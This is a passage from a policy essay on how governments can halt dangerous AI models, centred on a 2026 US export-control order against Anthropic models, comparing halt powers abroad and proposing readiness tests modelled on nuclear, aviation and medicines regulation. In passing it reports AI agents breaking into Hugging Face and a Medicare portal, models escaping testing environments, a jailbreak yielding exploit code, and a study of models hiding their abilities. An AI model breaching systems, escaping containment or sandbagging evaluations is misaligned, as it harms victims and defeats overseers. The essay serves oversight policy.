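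Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much milder technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

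The public evidence favors Anthropic on this point, although most of it comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the contents, since the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders would ask. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested its safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

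Officials may have had other worries. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would fit the letter's legal grounds better than a jailbreak does, but it wouldn't explain why the government also stopped Fable, which anyone could already buy.

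Some observers suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. A judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless", according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The dispute may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but it can't be the whole explanation, because within two weeks the administration was also restricting OpenAI, which had made its own deal with the Pentagon.

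Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable shows why voluntary cooperation isn't enough, whoever was right about the jailbreak. A company that thinks a warning is mistaken will keep selling its model, and sometimes the company will be wrong and only a government order can stop it.

### The negotiations

The government and Anthropic talked daily for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. Fable stayed blocked. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

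On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, customers got a slightly worse product and little extra safety.

The government gained more from Anthropic's other commitments. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after the company agreed, among other things, to look for security problems proactively. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These are some of the things a testing agency most needs, and the government had no clear legal right to them. But they are still only promises,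 and the company made them while its best products were off the market or had just returned.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

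OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. The company described its cooperation as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick had called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing the model publicly without approval. Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

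CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who confirmed on 7 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July. The public therefore got access 13 days after the first partners. CAISI did much more here than in the decision to stop Anthropic's models, in which it seems to have had little say.

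A White House official denied that there had been any approval, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and citing Executive Order 14409 as a bar on mandatory licensing. But the order simply doesn't authorize any licensing. It left Commerce's export powers in place, and ten days after the president signed the order, Lutnick used those powers to demand that Anthropic apply for a license.

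In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls, told a House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary process, according to S&P Global (2026). A person familiar with the June events had already described the arrangement to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". That description seems right, because OpenAI could legally have refused the White House's request but had just seen what happened to another company that refused.

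### Is using a model an export?

American export controls cover technology as well as goods. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides what needs a license, usually through public lists and rules. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that particular transactions need a license, starting immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters don't require public comment. Kessler said they don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments either, although those departments review ordinary license applications.

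The June letter could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer there, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule covers anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for that concern, but it calls applying these grounds to every foreigner in every country unprecedented.

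The main legal dispute is whether remote use of a model counts as an export. A customer types a prompt and gets text back, while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

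Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares Fable with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States can be a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. A Fable user receives only the model's answers, not even the object code.

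Commerce has two plausible replies. First, access does transfer something over time, because foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on huge numbers of its answers, which researchers call distillation. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese companies doing this. Second, Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build, say, a hacking tool. This argument would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all access only if the company's filters were unreliable, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also named the models themselves, not their outputs.

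Controlling the parameters would be legally simpler, but it would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, including some of the people best able to fix a faulty safeguard. It would hardly affect customers, because they never receive the parameters.

The order probably went beyond the law, at least for ordinary users, but a court may never rule that it did. Legion LegalTech, a software company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which presumably left the court with little to decide. Commerce could therefore still send a similar letter to another company. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish the technical thresholds that concern it, using an existing category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know the rule in advance.

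### Halt powers in other places

The European Union has the clearest legal power to withdraw a frontier model, while British ministers have none designed for the purpose. The table lists the main powers.

| Place | Who can act | What they can stop | Penalty for disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Department | Foreign access, and in practice all access | Civil and criminal penalties |
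| European Union | European Commission | Sale of a model in the EU | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Britain | Nobody specifically | Nothing specifically | None |
| China | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Services offered to the Chinese public | Penalties under cybersecurity and data laws |
| South Korea | Science minister | A company's violation of the AI law | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000 |
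| California | Nobody under its frontier AI law | Nothing, but the state can seek fines | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | Nobody under its frontier AI law | Nothing, but the state can seek fines | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

The EU's rules are oddly vague about when the European Commission can halt a model. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. To restrict, withdraw or recall a model, the Commission only has to consider the measure "necessary and appropriate". European courts would presumably expect strong evidence for the harshest remedy, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but nobody seems to have tested this yet.

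So far the European Commission appears only to have asked companies for information. It describes technical dialogue with companies as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there were and where they affected the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging European leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

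At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. In early 2025, South Korea's privacy commission got the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app for about two months. Privacy law can be a quick way to stop a service, but it gives a regulator no authority over a model with dangerous abilities, such as hacking, if the model handles personal data properly.

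British ministers can ask a company to withhold a model, and the AI Security Institute can warn it about weaknesses. In an extreme emergency, ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which Parliament wrote for floods, attacks and similar disasters. Some MPs want more specific powers. Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

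The British government rejected an AI "kill switch" in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). A British order could still stop a system running in a British data center, though it would do little against a model attacking British hospitals from California. Ministers don't seem fully convinced by their own argument, since Howse had reported a week earlier that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed a "power to stop" among ten gaps in British policy.

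China's power to halt a deployed model comes mainly from its 2023 rules on generative AI. Regulators can order a company to correct a violation and suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious. Many public chatbots also need a security assessment and registration before launch, so the state can keep a service from launching by not registering it. The rules mostly concern politically sensitive content and don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China.

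South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets the science minister investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company's duties include assessing and reducing the risks of models trained with the most computing power. An order might amount to a halt if the company couldn't comply while still selling the model, but a $20,000 fine wouldn't deter any frontier developer.

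A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. California's current law relies on disclosure and fines.

### Was the June order a good use of power?

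In June, both sides accepted that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Amodei had called for such a power days before Lutnick's letter, and Anthropic's statement on the order asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A sound process needs a defined trigger, a standard of evidence, a competent decision-maker, a time limit and a way to appeal, and the June order did badly on all five.

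Lutnick's letter set no threshold that another company could check its own model against. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't a national security threat because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos set. That is a rough capability threshold, but it doesn't define how badly the safeguards have to fail. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department whether the ability that worried it was unique to one developer's models, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

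Anthropic has since proposed a scale that could help with this. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. A regulator could use a similar scale and set the score at which a model comes off the market, a decision a company shouldn't make about its own product.

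The government also had little evidence, or at least showed little. On the day of the order, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and cited CAISI. Officials can't always wait for proof, because a bad jailbreak could do a lot of harm in a week. A good law would let officials halt a model for a few days on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence to extend the order. The government could show classified evidence to a judge in private.

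Lutnick, who signed the letter, had clear legal responsibility, but he is a former financier with no technical background in AI. The bureau under him knows export law but had little experience judging models. Kessler confirmed that the decision had no interagency review. The House members had asked whether Commerce followed the process that the 2018 act requires before it treats something as an emerging technology. Kessler answered that "is informed" letters don't need such a review, but that may not settle the matter, because Lutnick had also cited the emerging technology provision. A better procedure would require a written assessment from the government's own testers, even a two-page one, before the secretary could sign an order.

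The order applied "until further notice", and neither side has pointed to any conditions in it that Anthropic had to meet for it to be lifted. Sacks said publicly that the administration wanted the jailbreak patched. Under the 72-hour limit in ARI's plan, the order would have ended on the evening of Monday 15 June unless officials had gone to court. The evidence now public would probably not have been enough for a court.

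Appeal was the weakest part. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a company generally has to argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution. Anthropic understandably negotiated instead, since a lawsuit can take months and it needed the government's goodwill to get its models back quickly. The lawsuit came from a customer. An appeal is useful to an AI company only if a judge can hear it within days.

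These protections wouldn't slow an emergency order much. Except for the testers' short assessment, the checks would come after the order took effect, so it could still take a model offline the same evening.

### How much time does a halt buy?

Officials can halt a closed model because it runs on servers that a known company controls. A government can order websites to stop offering an open-weight model and cloud companies to stop running it, but people will keep the copies they have downloaded. To stop such a model, the government has to act before publication. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publication also permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor users, ban them or improve the safeguards.

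Halting a closed model is also less useful because open-weight models soon catch up. The strongest open model AISI tested trailed closed models in hacking skill by about four months on short tasks and just under seven months on a long simulated attack. If open models trail by *G* months and a government permanently halts a closed model when it is *a* months old, attackers lose that level of ability for about *G* − *a* months.

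| Age of the model when halted | Time gained with a 4-month gap | Time gained with a 7-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| New | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months | none | 1 month |

Anthropic turned Fable off three days after its release. On these figures, a permanent halt would have kept its abilities away from most attackers until some time between early October 2026 and early January 2027 if no other company had released a similar closed model, but OpenAI released one in July. The actual controls lasted 18 days, or 8 to 15 percent of that four-to-seven-month period.

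These estimates are rough. AISI measured only hacking and made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the real gap may be a little shorter. The gap was also narrowing, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But the closed models of April 2026 made unusually large jumps, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match them on the same schedule. A halt may also lengthen the gap, because open-weight developers would have fewer of the model's answers to learn from. This effect is probably small if the model has been on sale for months, since those developers will already have collected many of its answers.

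The extra time is useful only if defenders can use it to fix their systems. For its first two weeks, the June order also took Mythos 5 away from organizations that were using it to find flaws. Axios reported that the loss also stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. The arrangement of 26 June, which let only trusted organizations use the model, would have been a better starting point.

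### Internal use and dependent customers

An order to stop selling a model doesn't stop the company from using it. Under the June order, Anthropic's American employees could legally have kept using both models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI, so taking its products off the market would not have prevented either break-in. The EU's AI Act may have the same weakness. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a company's testing environment.

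To halt internal use, officials would need to know which models a company was running, on which machines and for what purpose. They would also need a way to check that the use had stopped, such as inspectors in the data center or tamper-resistant records from the chips. No government is known to have these capabilities routinely. An order could still have some effect, because many employees would know about a violation and some might report it, but a regulator that relied on whistleblowers would often learn of violations late.

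The longer a model has been on sale, the harder it is to halt, because customers come to depend on it. Fable had been available for three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working, so most customers could switch back. Even so, Legion told the court that the order threatened its existence. If hospitals, banks and software companies had built their systems around Fable for a year, turning it off on a Friday evening might have done more harm than a moderately serious jailbreak. Regulators could reduce this harm by requiring companies to keep an older model ready as a replacement, and by letting essential services keep limited access during a halt. Officials will still hesitate to switch off a model that millions of people use every day, so stopping a dangerous model is much easier before its release.

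## How can anyone tell whether a government is ready?

In June 2026 American officials took two models offline within a day, but they never showed that they could judge how dangerous the models were. A law that held back stronger models until the government was competent to oversee them would need a way to test for both abilities. Nuclear power, aviation and medicine already have rules that hold back some activity until a country's own regulator is good enough. Their experience also shows how an agency can pass an assessment and still be a poor regulator.

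### Countries new to nuclear power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the safe use of nuclear technology, advises countries that want their first nuclear plant. Its *Milestones Approach* splits the work into three phases. A government first works out whether it wants nuclear power. It then writes the laws, sets up the main organizations, including an independent regulator, and gets ready to invite bids. In the last phase, it builds the plant and prepares to run it. Each phase ends with a milestone, at which the government checks its progress on 19 issues and decides whether to go on. An IAEA official told Nuclear Engineering International that 17 of the 19 are "soft" matters such as law, economic studies and institutions. Getting from the first idea to a working plant usually takes 10 to 15 years.

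A government can ask the IAEA to review its progress in developing nuclear infrastructure. The IAEA's brochure *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* explains that the government evaluates itself first. IAEA reviewers then study its report and supporting documents, interview officials and make recommendations, and a later mission checks what the government has done about them. The reviewers don't grade the country, and it can ignore their advice. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Saudi Arabia's nuclear infrastructure* noted that any follow-up to the agency's 2018 review was at the state's discretion.

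The country's own regulator, which has to license the plant, makes the binding decision. This is slightly circular, since a weak regulator may be the reason the country isn't ready. The arrangement works only if the regulator is willing to make a powerful state company wait.

### The Emirati regulator, 2009 to 2020

The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear plants when a presidential decree created its Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) in September 2009. That date comes from *FANR, Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant, Unit 1 Operating License*, a factsheet from ENEC, the state company that developed the Barakah plant. OGN News gives the dates of the early licenses.

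| Date | Step | FANR's staff |
|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | Decree creates FANR | |
| March 2010 | First license | |
| July 2010 | License to prepare for construction | |
| November 2010 | | about 100 |
| July 2012 | License to build reactors 1 and 2 | |
| July 2014 | License to build reactors 3 and 4 | |
| 2015 | Owner applies to operate the plant | |
| 2018 | | 241 |
| February 2020 | License to operate reactor 1 | |

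FANR hired its first 100 people in about 14 months and planned to have 200 by 2012, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is faster than the British AI institute has grown, although FANR's figure presumably includes administrators. It relied heavily on foreigners, including William Travers, its director general in 2010, who had been an executive at the IAEA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Only citizens could sit on the board, and Emiratis gradually filled more of the other jobs, reaching 66 percent of the staff by 2018, according to Emirates 24/7. Rasheed later put the total staff at 254 in *76% of UAE’s nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis*, so the agency had almost stopped growing while it replaced its foreign experts.

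The operating license took the most work. FANR reviewed a 14,000-page application, carried out more than 185 inspections and asked for about 2,000 further pieces of information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*. It also had to certify the reactor's operators. The first group had 15 people, and certification was a key requirement for the license, according to World Nuclear News' *First Barakah operators receive regulatory certification*.

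The owner had planned to start the reactor in 2017, and builders finished it in 2018. It then stood idle until FANR issued a 60-year license on 17 February 2020, as Emirates 24/7's *Barakah Nuclear Power Plant's Unit 1 to begin operations* reported. Much of the delay occurred because the operating company had to train its staff. The regulator and the reactor belonged to the same state, which was spending more than $20 billion on the plant, so the wait is decent evidence that FANR enforced its requirements.

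FANR had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. The reactor was a South Korean design that Korean regulators had already studied, and it changed little in ten years. FANR could also hire people who had spent their careers licensing reactors, but nobody has that kind of experience with frontier models. Even with that help, independence was slow to develop. *Independent regulator to monitor UAE nuclear power* (Stanton, 2010) reported experts' view that it would take time, as it had in the West.

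The order of the licenses is the part most worth copying. FANR didn't need to be able to judge a working reactor in 2010, because it first had to judge a building site, then a design, and an operating company only after several more years of hiring and inspection. An AI law could also work in stages. The agency might start with hacking tests on models already on sale, and take on unreleased models and other dangers once it had done those tests properly.

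### Airlines from countries with weak oversight

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits governments' oversight of aviation and leaves the airlines to the governments. By January 2025 it had assessed 187 countries. Its auditors work through standard questions in eight areas, such as pilot licensing and accident investigation, and ICAO calculates a country's score as

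satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

South Africa scored 91.23 percent in 2023 and a preliminary 95.12 percent in April 2026, according to the law firm Deneys.

ICAO groups the questions under eight "critical elements". Five cover what a government has set up: laws, detailed regulations, an aviation authority, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three cover what it does with them: issuing licenses, inspecting license holders and getting problems fixed. If auditors find that a government lets an airline fly below minimum standards and that this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and tells its other members. ICAO can't ground airlines, but other governments can restrict flights.

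Since 1992 the FAA has assessed the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines want to fly to the United States, and its early assessments found two-thirds of them deficient, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024). Authorities that meet ICAO's standards go into Category 1 and the rest into Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can't start new routes to the United States or sell their flights under an American partner's code. They may be able to keep existing routes, as Costa Rica's airlines could after a 2019 downgrade. Flight Safety Foundation notes that a shortage of technical expertise or trained staff can be enough for a downgrade.

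This penalty falls on airlines, so they have a strong reason to press their own government for better inspectors. It also works without shutting down a country's entire aviation industry. A similar penalty for AI might let companies keep selling their current models while the government catches up.

In 2024 the FAA proposed removing a country from its ratings list after two years of inactivity instead of four, because ratings had proved unreliable once regular contact with the country's officials ended. Two years would be far too long for AI, because a government that could test the frontier models of late 2024 might be unable to test today's.

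### Medicines regulators and the weakest function

The World Health Organization (WHO) has the most detailed scoring system, which it uses to assess medicines regulators. A country that wants an assessment scores itself first. A team of WHO staff and experts from other countries' regulators then checks the scores, and the country can object to individual experts. WHO (2023) lists seven functions that every medicines regulator needs, including approving products, inspecting factories and watching for side effects. EMPHNET, a public health network, counts more than 260 indicators across the whole system.

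Assessors give an indicator 0 if there is no evidence for it, 0.25 if work has started and 0.75 if the practice is fully in place but new. A regulator gets the full point only if it has kept the practice up over time. The scores put each function on one of four levels. To reach level 3, which WHO describes as stable and well-functioning, a regulator has to meet all the indicators for levels 1 and 2 and 90 percent of those for level 3, and have a plan to meet the rest within a year. Its overall level is the level of its weakest function.

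WHO's rule is much harsher than ICAO's average. Suppose auditors asked an AI regulator 25 questions about each of four functions: understanding models, testing them, learning of incidents and halting deployments. If the regulator did perfectly on the first three but had no power to halt a model, it would score 75 percent under ICAO's formula but be placed at level 1 under WHO's rule. The harsher result is better for a capacity condition, because good tests can't stop a dangerous model if nobody has the authority to act on them.

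Vaccine makers lose business when their country's regulator is weak. UN agencies such as UNICEF generally buy vaccines that WHO has "prequalified", and a manufacturer can apply for prequalification only if its national regulator is at level 3 or counts as "functional", according to WHO's *Regulatory Agencies*. A draft procedure from WHO (2026) keeps the level 3 requirement. In 2022 only 56 countries, or 29 percent, had reached level 3 or 4, according to slides by Azatyan (2022). Mozambique became the tenth African country to do so in August 2026, according to WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*. An independent panel now advises WHO on whether the assessors' findings support the proposed level.

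### Agencies that only look capable

All these assessments rely a good deal on documents, which are easy to produce. WHO's assessors look at organization charts and mission statements to decide whether a regulator is independent of the companies it regulates. A similar check on CAISI's independence from politicians would show that it is a small center inside a standards agency, but not that the White House had removed a director after four days and later asked officials to report to it informally.

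Staff competence is even harder to read from documents. WHO mostly infers it from the regulator's work, though assessors sometimes go along on a factory inspection and watch. For the same reason, ICAO limits its remote checks mainly to what a government has set up. Even a full audit can be reassuring at the wrong moment. The Air Current reported that ICAO's auditors found no significant safety concerns at the FAA while lawmakers were criticizing its oversight of Boeing. (A significant safety concern is a high bar, so the auditors may still have found lesser problems.)

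In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock argue that governments often copy the laws, job titles and organization charts of successful agencies without acquiring the ability to do the work. They call this "isomorphic mimicry" and compare it to harmless snakes that have the coloring of venomous ones. The practice persists because donors and voters can see a new agency much more easily than they can tell whether it works.

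One way to tell is to give the government a small job and see what happens. Alberto Chong, Rafael La Porta and colleagues did this for *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014) by mailing ten letters to nonexistent businesses in each of 159 countries, all of which had agreed by treaty to return such mail. About 60 percent of the letters came back, after more than six months on average. The economists learned more from this than they could have from the countries' postal laws, and the postal services couldn't prepare because they didn't know about the test.

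Andrews and colleagues also warn against giving a new agency too much work too early, which they call "premature load bearing". Overloaded staff may keep filling in forms but stop doing the real checks, and the habit can outlast the overload. A capacity condition would create this kind of pressure, because billions of dollars in sales might depend on an office of 30 or 40 people. The office could block everything it didn't understand or approve everything that arrived with the right paperwork. Most officials would find it easier to approve until something went wrong.

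### Rehearsing an AI emergency

An exercise can reveal problems that a score based on documents misses. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States the best prepared of 195 countries for epidemics, with a score of 83.5 out of 100. That same year federal health officials ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise with 12 states in which an imaginary flu killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report in October described confusion over who was in charge and too little money for the response. Covid-19 arrived within months, and the exercise proved a better guide to the country's readiness than the index. But the government had done little about the findings by then, and an exercise is much less useful if nobody has to fix the problems it reveals.

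There have been few public exercises for AI emergencies. CISA, the American cyber defense agency, held the first federal one in June 2024. More than 50 experts from agencies, companies and allied governments spent four hours on a simulated security incident involving an AI system and practiced sharing information about it. About 150 people took part in a second exercise that September. In January 2025 CISA used the lessons in a playbook for voluntary information sharing. CISA published no response times or scores, so outsiders can't tell how well the participants did. In spring 2026 CISA spent weeks without access to Mythos, which suggests that the exercises hadn't settled how it would get access to a dangerous new model.

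The research institute RAND has run "Day After" exercises in which players act as the president's national security advisers. In a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND described in 2025, they face a wave of cyberattacks without knowing that AI agents are responsible. The players badly needed to know who was behind the attacks, because responding to a hostile government is different from responding to software that nobody controls. The exercise usefully shows what officials would need to know, but not whether the real government could find it out, because the players could make decisions without finding a duty lawyer, getting a company's logs or writing an order that a court would uphold.

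No public exercise seems to have timed how long a government takes to get from a warning to a lawful halt. The best figures come from real events. In Australia, for example, OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat unread for 36 hours.

### What AI readiness indices measure

Existing AI readiness indices mostly measure whether a country can use AI or profit from it. Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index assesses readiness to use AI in public services. Its 2024 edition ranked the United States first, based on 40 indicators covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers digital infrastructure, workers' skills, innovation, and regulation and ethics. The regulation and ethics category comes closest to oversight, but it measures how well a country's laws adapt to digital business and how effective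 its government is in general. A country could score very well on both indices without employing anyone who has tested a frontier model.

American policy papers use "readiness" just as loosely. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, divides it into talent, adoption and foresight. A government could meet this definition without having a plan for an AI incident. Adoption means buying and using AI tools, which may add to the government's risks. Foresight is closer to oversight, and the brief recommends that Congress establish CAISI in law and increase its funding, but it also recommends that forecasters help identify regulations to remove.

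IFP more usefully treats readiness as preventing "moments of surprise" by anticipating what models will be able to do. Such surprises could at least be counted. But none of these approaches checks whether officials can learn of an incident overnight or get a model switched off.

### Tests that a government could fail

A capacity condition would work better if it used regular performance tests, some of them unannounced. The targets below are starting points that a legislature could adjust after the first few rounds of testing.

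| Function | What to measure | First target |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Time to answer a minister's question, with evidence | 3 working days |
| Testing | Days from access to a usable result, and share of planted abilities found | 7 days, 9 out of 10 |
| Learning of incidents | Hours from a report to a decision by an official who can act | 4 hours, at any time of day |
| Halting | Hours from an alert to a lawful order, and from the order to a confirmed shutdown | 24 hours, then 6 |

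For the understanding test, someone outside the agency should choose the question. A good one from IFP is whether the AI systems already running on the government's most sensitive networks have flaws that an attacker could exploit. IFP says many such questions go unanswered because nobody has the resources to answer them. Auditors could also ask the agency to forecast what the next models will be able to do, and score the forecasts later. A common method squares the gap between the probability and the outcome. If officials gave an 80 percent chance to an ability that then appeared, their penalty would be (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. An agency that always said 50 percent would average 0.25, so a higher average would mean its forecasts were worse than saying 50 percent every time.

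Speed alone is a dangerous measure of testing, because the weakest test gives the quickest result. The agency should also have to find abilities that somebody has deliberately hidden in a model. A team that included AISI researchers set up such a test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). They trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and asked other experts to identify the ones that did. The experts couldn't do it reliably. Extra training on the task did bring out the hidden abilities, but testers can use that method only if the company lets them train the model. A government that failed this test might therefore need better access more than better staff.

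The test would need a fairly large number of planted abilities. If an agency found ten out of ten, its true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 74 percent, since an agency with that rate would find all ten about one time in 20.

Incident drills are an inexpensive way to test whether a government is ready. A company could send a realistic report at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, without telling the officials who receive it that it is a drill, and an auditor could time the response. The drill should end when officials make a decision, such as warning a victim or asking the company to stop an AI agent, because an automatic acknowledgment doesn't protect anyone.

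In a halt drill, officials would have to write a short technical assessment, name their legal authority and sign an order, which a retired judge would then review. The company would shut down a test copy of the model. About half the drills should be false alarms, because otherwise an agency could get a perfect score by halting everything. Some of the false alarms should come from a credible source with a plausible report, as the warning about Fable did.

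Somebody independent has to run the tests. National auditors such as America's Government Accountability Office and Britain's National Audit Office could time the drills now, since that takes little knowledge of AI. Tests with planted models require specialists, and the obvious ones work at other countries' institutes. WHO similarly borrows assessors from other regulators. But it's hard to imagine the present White House letting British officials grade CAISI, so a university or a federally funded laboratory might be more acceptable. The auditors could publish the times and success rates without revealing the test questions, and the scores should expire after a year at most.

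### A rough score for the United States, Britain and the EU

Nobody has run these tests, but the events of 2026 allow a provisional score for each ability. A 0 means the ability doesn't exist yet. A 1 means it exists in law or on an organization chart, with little public sign that it works properly. A 2 means it has worked at least once, and a 3 means it has worked repeatedly at about the right speed.

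| Function | United States | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Learning of incidents | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Halting | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average, as a share of the maximum | 50% | 42% | 33% |
| Weakest function | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Britain gets the highest score for understanding because its institute regularly measures how fast models' hacking skills improve and how far open-weight models trail. There is less evidence for other dangers. The institute's quick results on Mythos would meet the testing target, but Britain loses a point because the institute temporarily lost access to new American models in September. Britain has no AI incident reporting law in force and no power designed to halt a model.

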